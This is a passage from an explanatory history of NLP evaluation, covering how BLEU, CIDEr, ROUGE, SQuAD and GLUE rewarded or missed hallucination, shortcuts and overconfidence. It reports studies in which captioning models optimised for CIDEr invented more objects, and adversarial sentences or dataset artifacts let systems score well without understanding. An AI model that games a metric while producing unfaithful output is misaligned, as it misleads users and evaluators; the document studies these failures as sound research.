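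Statistical significance tests, which check whether a difference could be due to chance, also became rarer. Their use peaked in 2011, when 65% of papers included one, and fell sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, which rules out such a test because the earlier system's translations are missing. Copied scores also may not be comparable. Marie and colleagues raised one system's BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8 just by changing how they split the text into words and normalised its punctuation.

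They also replaced the last sentence of that system's output with an empty line, and the score stayed at 25.5. When they replaced it with one word repeated 10,000 times, the score fell to 18.7, a bigger change than most researchers hoped to gain in a paper.

BLEU's critics had won much of the technical argument, but most papers still reported the score. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using it because it let them compare their work with earlier papers, and because they felt they knew what a one-point difference meant. Some reviewers also asked for it.

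### Fluent translations of something else

These habits mattered more once neural networks replaced the older statistical systems, because the two fail differently. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems of both kinds on five sorts of text, including laws, medical documents and film subtitles. The systems scored about the same on new text of the sort they were trained on, but the neural ones usually scored worse on unfamiliar text, sometimes far worse. When trained on medical documents and tested on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 points and the statistical one 10.2.

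Koehn and Knowles warned that fluent output unrelated to the source would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text. A neural system trained only on software manuals translated the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Switches to paused", and one trained only on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless.

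BLEU scores did reflect the collapse on unfamiliar text, but few headline scores covered such text. Smaller inventions could go undetected even in familiar material. In another comparison, a neural and a statistical system both scored 34.5 on a set of news stories. One sentence said that police "einkesselte" a man, meaning that they closed in on him. The neural system wrote that police "stabbed him", while the statistical system left the German word in place.

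Leaving a word untranslated is a rough form of abstention, because the reader can see that something is missing, as with "onion/bow" in ALPAC's samples. Neither the untranslated "einkesselte" nor the wrong translation "stabbed" matches the reference, so the two sentences get the same BLEU score. A developer who watched only the score had no reason to prefer a system that left unknown words untranslated over one that replaced them with wrong translations.

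Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, gave the problem the name still used today. They found that leading systems could produce translations "completely untethered from the source material", and that a simple search could find examples. According to a summary by the blogger anwarvic, in *Hallucination*, they took German sentences that a system had translated acceptably, inserted one extra word or punctuation mark, and looked for new translations that shared almost nothing with the old ones. They succeeded with 73% of sentences when the system chose the likeliest word at each step, and with 48% when it searched more widely. These figures come from deliberate attempts to break the system, and the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

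In a later experiment at Microsoft, as anwarvic describes it, researchers added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 genuine ones and trained systems on the mixture. BLEU on the ordinary test set barely changed, but some of the systems frequently hallucinated on 21 sentences connected with the mismatched pairs. A team that checked only its test score would have had little reason to suspect the training data.

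### Objects missing from the picture

Image captioning offers better evidence of how a metric affects a system, because researchers trained the same models with and without the metric. The standard metric, CIDEr, compares a caption's n-grams with those in captions people wrote for the same picture, and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the whole collection.

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared generated captions with the contents of the pictures. They used images in which people had labelled 80 kinds of object, and counted an object as invented if it appeared in neither the labels nor any human caption. Their metric, CHAIR, gives both the share of captions that name at least one absent object and the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. On the usual test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an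 absent object.

CIDEr could give captions that mentioned invented objects higher scores than accurate ones. For a photograph of a woman on the telephone, one model's caption added that she was sitting on a bench. There was no bench, but the caption scored 0.87. Another model's caption, "A woman is talking on a cell phone", scored 0.54.

Five of the models came in two versions. One was trained only to predict the words of human captions, and the other received further training that directly rewarded higher CIDEr scores.

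| Model | CIDEr, word prediction only | CIDEr, after optimising CIDEr | Captions with an absent object, word prediction only | Captions with an absent object, after optimising CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

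CIDEr rose for all five models, but the three that were best at describing pictures also invented objects more often, and TopDown's rate of invention rose by more than half. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr did not penalise invented objects enough to prevent this. Another model learned to write captions that a second network couldn't tell from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, and its rate of invention fell from 10.7% to 8.2%.

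This is fairly direct evidence that optimising for a score can make a model invent more, though the effect was not universal and depended on how the model chose its words. When the optimised Att2In model took the most likely word at each step, its rate was 10.8%, the same as the earlier version's rate with a wider search. Most of the invention was also present before CIDEr was optimised. When TopDown had been trained only to imitate human captions, it named absent objects in 8.4% of its captions, about three fifths of its rate after optimisation.

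The errors suggest that image-captioning models invented objects based on word associations. For example, they added laptops beside cats and dining tables under things described as "sitting". Rohrbach and colleagues found that the models that invented more tended to make mistakes that a program predicting words without seeing the picture would also make.

### Summaries that their sources do not support

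Summarisation systems had long copied whole sentences, which rarely makes a summary false. Neural systems instead wrote their own sentences. Cao and colleagues inspected headlines that a leading system had produced by shortening news sentences, and found false statements in nearly 30% of them.

In one source sentence, the return of Bosnian Muslim refugees was postponed after a United Nations agency pulled out of a joint scheme. The system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unher pulled out of bosnia", which misstates both what was postponed and what the agency left. But four of its nine words match the five-word reference headline, which gives it a ROUGE-1 score of 0.57, compared with an average of about 0.34 for systems of this type.

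Developers could sometimes make summaries more faithful and raise their scores at the same time. Cao and colleagues extracted short statements of fact from each source sentence and gave their system both the statements and the sentence. False summaries fell by 80%, and ROUGE-1 rose by about three points over their baseline. ROUGE alone would not have revealed the drop in false summaries.

In the most detailed study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google used 500 BBC news articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words the article did not support. They were told to ignore the summary's quality in other respects. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked the same word.

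By this standard, between 73.1% and 79.3% of the systems' summaries contained unsupported material, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written theirs as opening sentences for the articles, and often included a full name, a date or some background that the rest of the article left out. The annotators separated these additions from cases where a summary garbled something the article did contain, which happened in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and between 16.9% and 19.9% of the systems'.

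So the systems had learned from examples in which good summaries regularly contained facts that weren't in the article. They learned to add facts too, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check the summaries with unsupported content. For the best system, BERTS2S, they agreed that only 7.8% of all its summaries had unsupported content but were true. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were accurate and did not check them.

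A guessed detail raises a summary's ROUGE score if it matches the journalist's summary, and lowers it only a little if it doesn't. ROUGE scores therefore correlated only weakly, at about 0.20, with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. In one system's summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. That summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, compared with the system's average of 30.0 over the 500 articles.

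Maynez and colleagues had more success with a program that estimates whether one text follows from another, a relation called entailment. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness. When they used it to choose the best-supported of the four systems' summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so the more faithful method would have ranked below BERTS2S on a ROUGE leaderboard. Some of that fall was inevitable, because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S.

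### The case for cheap scores

Most of these critics kept using the metrics they criticised, for good reasons. Hill climbing needs far more scores than a panel of translators could provide. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought many tasks would be infeasible without automatic metrics, and Reiter's figures support using BLEU for the purpose its inventors proposed.

The more faithful systems also often scored higher. BERTS2S had the highest ROUGE scores and the largest share of faithful summaries. Captioning models with better scores generally invented fewer objects, at least until developers optimised the score itself. BLEU fell steeply when nearly all of a system's output was wrong. Koehn and Knowles tested English-to-Spanish systems with only a thousandth of the available training data. The neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the source and scored 1.6 points, compared with 16.4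 for the statistical system.

The field never relied on automatic scores alone. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes a shared task with entries from 14 teams, in which people judged both the fluency of the translations and how much of the meaning they preserved. Organisers of shared tasks collected such judgements, but most researchers didn't collect them for their own papers. Word overlap was a reasonable guide to overall quality among similar systems, but a much weaker guide to faults that affected a few sentences badly or that also appeared in the references.

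### Learned metrics and checks against the source

Some replacements for word-overlap scores still compared the output with a reference text but no longer required identical words. BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context, so "firm" can match "company". This lets it recognize a faithful paraphrase, but a plausible falsehood may also be close in meaning to the truth. Maynez and colleagues found that BERTScore's correlation with faithfulness was 0.19, no better than ROUGE-1's.

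COMET, which appeared in 2020, is a neural network that learns from human ratings of translations. Its standard version reads the source sentence as well as the output and the reference, so it can in principle detect when a translation departs from its source. WMT also improved the human judgements behind such metrics. From 2021, its tests of metrics used professional translators, who marked each error and graded its severity. In the usual scheme, a minor error counts for 1 point, a major one for 5, and a passage that is not a translation at all for 25. Translation research thus again penalised worse mistakes more heavily, a practice the air-travel tests had dropped in 1993.

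Learned metrics match these expert judgements much better than BLEU does, but they detect only some invented content. Early versions of COMET were not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. By 2023, detectors built specifically for hallucinated translations were outperforming classifiers based on general quality estimates. WMT still used human annotation for its official rankings in 2025.

Other researchers checked the output against its source instead of against a reference. In a 2018 blog post, *Hallucination in Neural NLG*, Reiter proposed measuring "content fidelity" by extracting what a text states and confirming each item. *FEQA* (2020) uses questions and answers to do this for summaries, on the principle that a question that a faithful summary answers should have the same answer in the document.

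Maynez and colleagues tried a similar method and found that its correlation with faithfulness was only 0.04. In one case, a system wrote that a coal mine "has collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in the article, and passed the summary.

A check against the source can also reward a summariser that only copies the article's first sentence, since the copy will never contradict the article. *FEQA* reports that factual errors become more common as systems copy less. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* by forcing systems to reword more and more of the text. Factuality generally fell, at a rate that depended partly on the training data. They proposed scores that adjust for the amount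 of rewording, so that a system could not come first just by copying.

CHAIR has the same weakness, since a caption that mentions no objects cannot mention one that is absent from the image. It has nevertheless stayed in use longer than the captioning models it was built for. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) used it to count invented objects in the long descriptions vision-language models write when asked to describe an image in detail.

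## Reading tests and the GLUE leaderboards, 2016 to 2021

A program can check a short answer or a label much more reliably than a translation or a summary. From 2016 to 2021, the best-known leaderboards in language research used tasks in which a system picked a phrase out of a passage or chose a label for a pair of sentences. Systems soon passed the human scores on these tests, and current models have far surpassed them. The figures now matter only as a historical record of which mistakes lowered a system's score while researchers were developing the first large pretrained language models, such as Google's BERT (2018).

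### Questions with a guaranteed answer

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contained 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers, so every answer was a run of words in the paragraph (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, *SQuAD*, 2016).

SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match counts answers identical to one a person gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 also gives partial credit for shared words. If the human answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system answers "monsoon trough", exact match is 0 but F1 is about 0.67.

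A blank answer scored 0 on both metrics. Since the paragraph always contained the answer, a system could never gain by declining to answer, and even a poor guess might score by sharing a word with the answer key. The workers who supplied extra answers for the development and test questions could leave a question blank, and at least one of them did so on 2.6% of the questions.

Scores on SQuAD rose quickly. The first baseline had an F1 of 51.0, against 86.8 for people, and *NewsQA* (2016) reports that the best published system had reached 77.8 by November 2016. The human score depended on how it was measured. *NewsQA* used another method and got 80.7, about ten points below the figure it quotes from SQuAD's creators.

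Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether reading comprehension systems understood paragraphs or only matched keywords. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer was John Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, a strong system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

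A program made such sentences by replacing names, numbers and other words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The main test tried up to five sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the system's score the most. On 1,000 questions, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

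People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test kept the worst of several attempts and people occasionally make mistakes. A fairer comparison uses one added sentence chosen at random. People then lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems still fell to an average of about 46.6.

Adding the sentences also changed how the systems ranked. The system that led on the original paragraphs, with 81.1, scored 39.4 on the main test. The seventh-place system, with 78.5 on the original paragraphs, did best on the main test, with 46.6, but that result did not count toward its rank on the SQuAD leaderboard.

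### SQuAD 2.0 rewards declining

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) attributed part of the problem to the guarantee that every question had an answer in its paragraph. A system only had to select the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported it. They added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs appeared to answer but did not. One asked for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentioned the treaty without naming it, then named the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which was a plausible wrong answer.

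On these questions, a system scored 1 for declining to answer and 0 for giving any answer. The table compares systems of the same design, trained and tested on each version.

| System | F1 on SQuAD 1.1 | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Declining every question | 0 | 48.9 |

When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the tempting phrase that the question's writer had in mind. Systems spotted unanswerable questions much more easily when a program had written them. The best system scored 89.6 on a development set with program-written unanswerable questions, compared with 67.6 on the set with human-written ones.

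Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang made SQuAD 2.0 the main benchmark on the official leaderboard. Systems now lost points on the headline score for answering questions that the text could not answer. In this case, the community stopped tolerating a confident error soon after critics had described it. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a 2021 overview, systems passed the human score within about a year.

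SQuAD 2.0's new rule covered only some confident errors. As with TREC's NIL questions, "no answer" was a claim about the text that could be wrong. The benchmark therefore trained systems to recognise when a passage contained no answer, but did not reward them for withholding low-confidence answers.

### Unanswerable questions that designers removed

Other datasets had acquired unanswerable questions by accident, and their creators removed them. For NewsQA, workers wrote questions after seeing only a summary of a news story, and 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the full text. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that the final dataset excluded these questions. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions paired with documents, likewise left out documents that lacked the answer.

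Natural Questions, which Google released in 2019, initially kept questions that had no answer on the page. The questions came from real searches, and Google Research's *Natural Questions* explains that annotators read through a whole Wikipedia page for each one, as if they wanted to know the answer themselves. The original task let a system respond that the page had no answer.

The version of Natural Questions that became a standard test of factual knowledge no longer gave credit for leaving a question blank, because every question in it had an answer. Lee, Chang and Toutanova created it for *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), in which they had systems search all of Wikipedia instead of reading one given page. They kept only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or parts of words) and scored systems by exact match. This reduced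 the original development set of 7,830 questions to a test set of 3,610.

Lee and colleagues justified the length limit by saying that long answers tend to look like extracts. They did not discuss the unanswerable questions, but there was a good reason to leave them out, because a question was labelled "unanswerable" when one particular page lacked the answer, and another page might well have it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and a multilingual dataset, and found that some were of this kind while others were unclear or rested on a false premise.

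*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) sampled 100 of the unanswerable items and classified 20 as non-questions, including "all i want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". It also warned that any system with real users should expect such input. The open version was a cleaner test of retrieval, but it no longer tested whether a system could recognise a question it should not answer. Researchers later gave the same questions to language models with no documents to consult, for which this ability was especially important.

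### Nine tasks, one number

While SQuAD tested a single skill, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks. These included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. The leaderboard ranked systems by the plain average of their nine task scores. If a task had two metrics, the website averaged them to get the task's score.

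GLUE weighted its tasks equally, so small tasks had a great deal of influence on the overall score. WNLI, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, had 146 test items, while a task on detecting duplicate questions from the website Quora had 391,000. One WNLI item counted roughly 2,700 times as much as one pair of Quora questions. In May 2019, no system on the leaderboard had beaten the 65.1% that came from always choosing WNLI's more common label. Within months, a trick for generating extra training data had raised the best score to 90.4%, a gain large enough to add 2.8 points to the overall average.

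Nangia and Bowman set the human baseline for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). For each task, they gave paid workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority label from five workers on up to 500 test items. The average score was 87.1, which they called a conservative estimate. On the Quora task, BERT had an F1 of 72.1 and the workers 59.5, but BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs. On the grammar task, linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored about five points higher than the workers.

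In early July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE appeared, the best system scored 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human baseline. In the same period, systems did much worse than people on GLUE's diagnostic set, 1,100 examples that experts had written to test negation, quantifiers, word order and similar features. For instance, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird". *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports that systems scored 0.42 on this set and people 0.80, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfection 1. On some features, systems did no better than chance.

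The GLUE website required predictions on the diagnostic set and displayed the results, but left them out of the average score. GLUE's designers had hand-picked the examples and did not expect them to reflect performance in ordinary use, so they offered the set for analysing errors, "not as a benchmark". Leaving the results out was reasonable, but it meant a system could lead the leaderboard while failing at negation.

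SuperGLUE was a harder set of eight tasks, two of which came from GLUE in some form. Its designers found no fair way to weight the tasks and again counted them equally. The average still excluded the diagnostic set, and it also excluded a new test for gender bias. People scored 89.8 and the best BERT-based baseline 71.5. By January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa had reached 90.3. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later argued that the human baselines were too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance, partly because estimates for some tasks used only 100 test items.

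SuperGLUE admitted only tasks with an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgement. Its designers rejected some text-generation tasks because of the known faults of BLEU and ROUGE. This kept unreliable metrics out of the benchmark, but it also meant that a model's tendency to invent content could not affect its score. A system also had to answer every item. Some tasks had a label for questions the text leaves open, but none had a label for a system's uncertainty about its own answer.

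These limits mattered more because people treated the average as a general marker of progress in the field, as Raji and colleagues observe, and not just as a score on eight or nine particular tasks.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Several GLUE tasks tested natural language inference. A system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Doing this reliably should require reading the premise.

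In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier chose the right label 67.0% of the time on SNLI, a large dataset built from photo captions, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset and one of GLUE's nine tasks, compared with about 35% for the same guessing strategy.

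The clues came from how workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label. For a contradiction, they often added "no" or "nobody", or said someone was sleeping. For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. A lower score on the second group was expected, because it contained the items where the clues didn't help. A score of 72.7% on three-way choices also shows that the system made some use of the premise. Still, its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it could do inference.

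In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six, their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label, and on one of those it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. On the other four it did no better than the baseline, so the fault was common but avoidable. GLUE's designers had checked their diagnostic set for such clues and found that classifiers that were not given the premise scored close to chance. But the diagnostic set did not count towards the GLUE average, which included MultiNLI.

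In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models took a different shortcut by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made from its own words. The assumption usually held in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. Their test, HANS, had 30,000 examples, half of which contradicted it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor."

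"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, and BERT did best on the ordinary test set, with 84.1%. The HANS dataset included examples that broke a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. On those examples, most of the systems' scores were under 10%, where guessing at random would get 50%. BERT scored 0% when the subject and object had changed places. Online workers also found HANS fairly hard, with 76% correct overall, but they did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked.

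McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data. Most of the systems did very well on HANS after this, although the decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, still failed where word order mattered. Scores on MultiNLI, which counted toward the leaderboard, changed little or fell.

| System | MultiNLI score before | MultiNLI score after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 84.4% |
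| ESIM | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| Decomposable attention | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 63.9% |

Correcting this fault would have raised BERT's score on one of GLUE's nine tasks by 0.3 points and lowered SPINN's by three. The correction may also have been narrower than the HANS scores suggest. When McCoy and colleagues withheld certain sentence types from the extra training data, BERT handled some of them but scored 0% on others. Researchers were still trying to remove such shortcuts seven years later, in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

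### Confidence that no leaderboard counted

Other researchers were studying whether systems' confidence matched their accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked well on most of their image and document datasets.

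A network gives each possible label a raw score z and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all labels j).

Suppose three labels have raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. With T = 1, the first label gets a probability of about 94%. With T = 2, it gets about 74%. Developers choose the T whose probabilities best fit held-out data. Changing T does not change the order of the labels, so the system gives the same answers and its accuracy stays the same. Correcting the probabilities therefore does not improve a system's position on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

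Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, let a system trained on SQuAD decline questions and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and five other datasets. The system was overconfident on unfamiliar material. When it declined questions based on its own probabilities, it could answer 48% of all questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct. With a second model trained to predict its errors, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy. Xin and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, wrote that researchers had rarely studied declining to answer in language tasks, and proposed a change to training that improved confidence estimates.

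None of this work affected the main rankings. GLUE and SuperGLUE scored only a system's final answers, using accuracy, F1, exact match and correlation with the correct labels or ratings. SQuAD 2.0 came closest to rewarding good confidence estimates, since a system had to estimate whether an answer existed, but its score did not depend on how confident the system was in the answers it gave.

Models can still improve at something that no leaderboard rewards. Xin and colleagues found that newer pretrained models were better at their tasks and at estimating their own confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that network design seemed to matter a great deal. The scoring rules gave developers little to gain from working on calibration, but that doesn't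 mean calibration had to get worse.

### Harder tests and new kinds of ranking

The critics and the benchmark builders were often the same people. Jia and Liang helped create SQuAD 2.0 a year after their attack on the original. Samuel Bowman worked on GLUE, SuperGLUE, and the study by Gururangan and colleagues that exposed the clues in MultiNLI. Researchers in these years acknowledged the faults of their tests and published several remedies.

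CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, borrowed from software engineering the idea of testing each behaviour separately. A developer writes many small cases for one ability, such as handling negation. The developer can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the place name in a complaint about an airline, and check whether the system's answer changes. Developers learned far more about what to fix from the resulting table of failure rates than from an average score, and the tests revealed bugs in commercial systems that had already been tested extensively. But each team could write its own cases, and CheckList did not combine the results into a single score for ranking systems.

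Dynabench (2021) set out to change the rankings. People use the platform to write examples that fool current systems, and the organisers can add new rounds as systems improve. The overview *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes a leaderboard that combined accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, with weights that each user could set. A user who cared about robustness could therefore see a different system in first place. The leaderboard included neither calibration nor a penalty for wrong answers, so it could not show users which system was least likely to mislead them.

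Of all these efforts, SQuAD 2.0 did most to change what an established leaderboard rewarded. SuperGLUE made the tasks harder but still averaged scores across them, while HANS and the harder subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI remained optional. In 2021, the AI Index, an annual report on progress in the field, still used SuperGLUE and SQuAD to represent language technology as a whole. Developers of the larger models that followed turned to exam-style tests such as MMLU, which ranked models by the percentage of questions they answered correctly.

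## What authors and reviewers rewarded in the leaderboard years

First place on GLUE or SQuAD mattered because reviewers accepted papers that reported it and authors thought it worth pursuing. In about 2020, researchers began to study these habits through surveys, interviews and counts of published papers. The results support much of what experienced critics had said for years, but most concern how narrow the research had become. Only a few address which model failures the field tolerated.

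### An unpopular habit

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language researchers in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with each of 32 statements about the field and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. Although 480 people finished the survey, the results cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Those 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met that condition.

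| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

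These percentages exclude people who took no side. The sample was also skewed. Americans made up 58% of it but only 35% of ACL members, nearly three quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The true figure for benchmarks could well be lower than 88%, though only a severe skew would mean that the majority view was actually a minority one.

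Nearly everyone thought the field cared too much about benchmarks, but it carried on. One explanation is that no single author could change what reviewers looked for, and a record score was the safest thing to offer them. Another is that researchers may avoid a topic they think important if they expect colleagues not to value it, as Michael and colleagues point out. This could explain some of the behaviour, since survey respondents underestimated how many others shared their doubts. But the first explanation is more likely, because respondents still expected 65% to agree, so most of them already believed that the critics were in the majority.

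### What got a paper accepted

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers from different institutions, countries and career stages between November 2022 and May 2023. The interviewees saw a better benchmark score as the only kind of result that needed no further justification to reviewers. One said that the typical paper's immediate goal was "to get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table" (results tables print the best score in bold).

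Interviewees also described research as moving in waves. After a new method such as BERT appeared, many papers applied it to one task after another and reported the gains. Once the easy gains were gone, more researchers turned to the method's flaws, including bias and wasteful use of data. Most interviewees looked down on the first kind of work, which some called pushing numbers, but thought it helped a young researcher's career. The field did reward finding faults, but that work tended to become prominent only after the method had spread.

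The twenty-six interviews show how researchers understood the rules they worked under, but they can't establish how common any of this was. The researchers' account fits an earlier argument by Anna Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein, in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (2020), that reviewers with too little time and unclear criteria fall back on shortcuts, such as asking whether a system beats the state of the art. Rogers and Augenstein relied mainly on knowledge of the review process and didn't measure how often reviewers did this. The field's growth makes the time pressure plausible. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 authors in ACL publications in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, and one senior interviewee said that most reviewers were now junior researchers.

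Published papers are firmer evidence of what authors thought would impress. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, finding 59 across more than 3,500 sentences.

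Performance appeared most often, in 96% of the 100 papers, usually as an improvement over earlier work on some metric. It was followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). Only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet a social need. Only two papers raised possible harms, and one of those mentioned them without discussing them.

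Deciding what a sentence praises takes judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences, but their agreement on which values a whole paper contained was only moderate after correcting for chance. The sample covers machine learning in general, including language research, and contains only successful papers. Without a matching set of rejected or rarely cited papers, we can't tell whether talk of performance helped these papers succeed. The sample also ends just before 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement of broader impact.

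Birhane and colleagues found that the papers they studied consistently measured performance as the average correctness of individual predictions, weighting every test item equally, without discussing the choice. They object that such an average can neglect people who are poorly represented in the data. It also treats harmless and dangerous mistakes alike, as word error rate did in speech recognition. Authors had little reason to change the measure if reviewers were content with it.

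### What users want and a rank leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to explain why a leaderboard can favour models that few people want. They treat the leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compare it with the model's users, who also care about speed, size, energy use, fairness and reliability on unfamiliar input.

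Suppose three existing models score 78%, 81% and 92% on a benchmark. A new model enters with 82%, and its developers raise this to 91%. It now makes half as many errors, which any user would welcome, but it is still in second place. A further improvement from 91% to 92.1% would put it first, although users might barely notice. If only rank is rewarded, any rise in rank counts, including a move from third place to second, but an improvement that leaves the order unchanged does not.

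Leaderboard rankings also don't account for the computing power a model needs to make predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3 set records on several tasks in 2020, but its 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, made it too large for most researchers to reproduce. Its benchmark scores would have been the same if it had needed a tenth of the computing power. Nor does withstanding misleading input raise a model's rank unless the test includes such input. As an example, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite question-answering systems, which could not reliably decline unanswerable questions before SQuAD 2.0.

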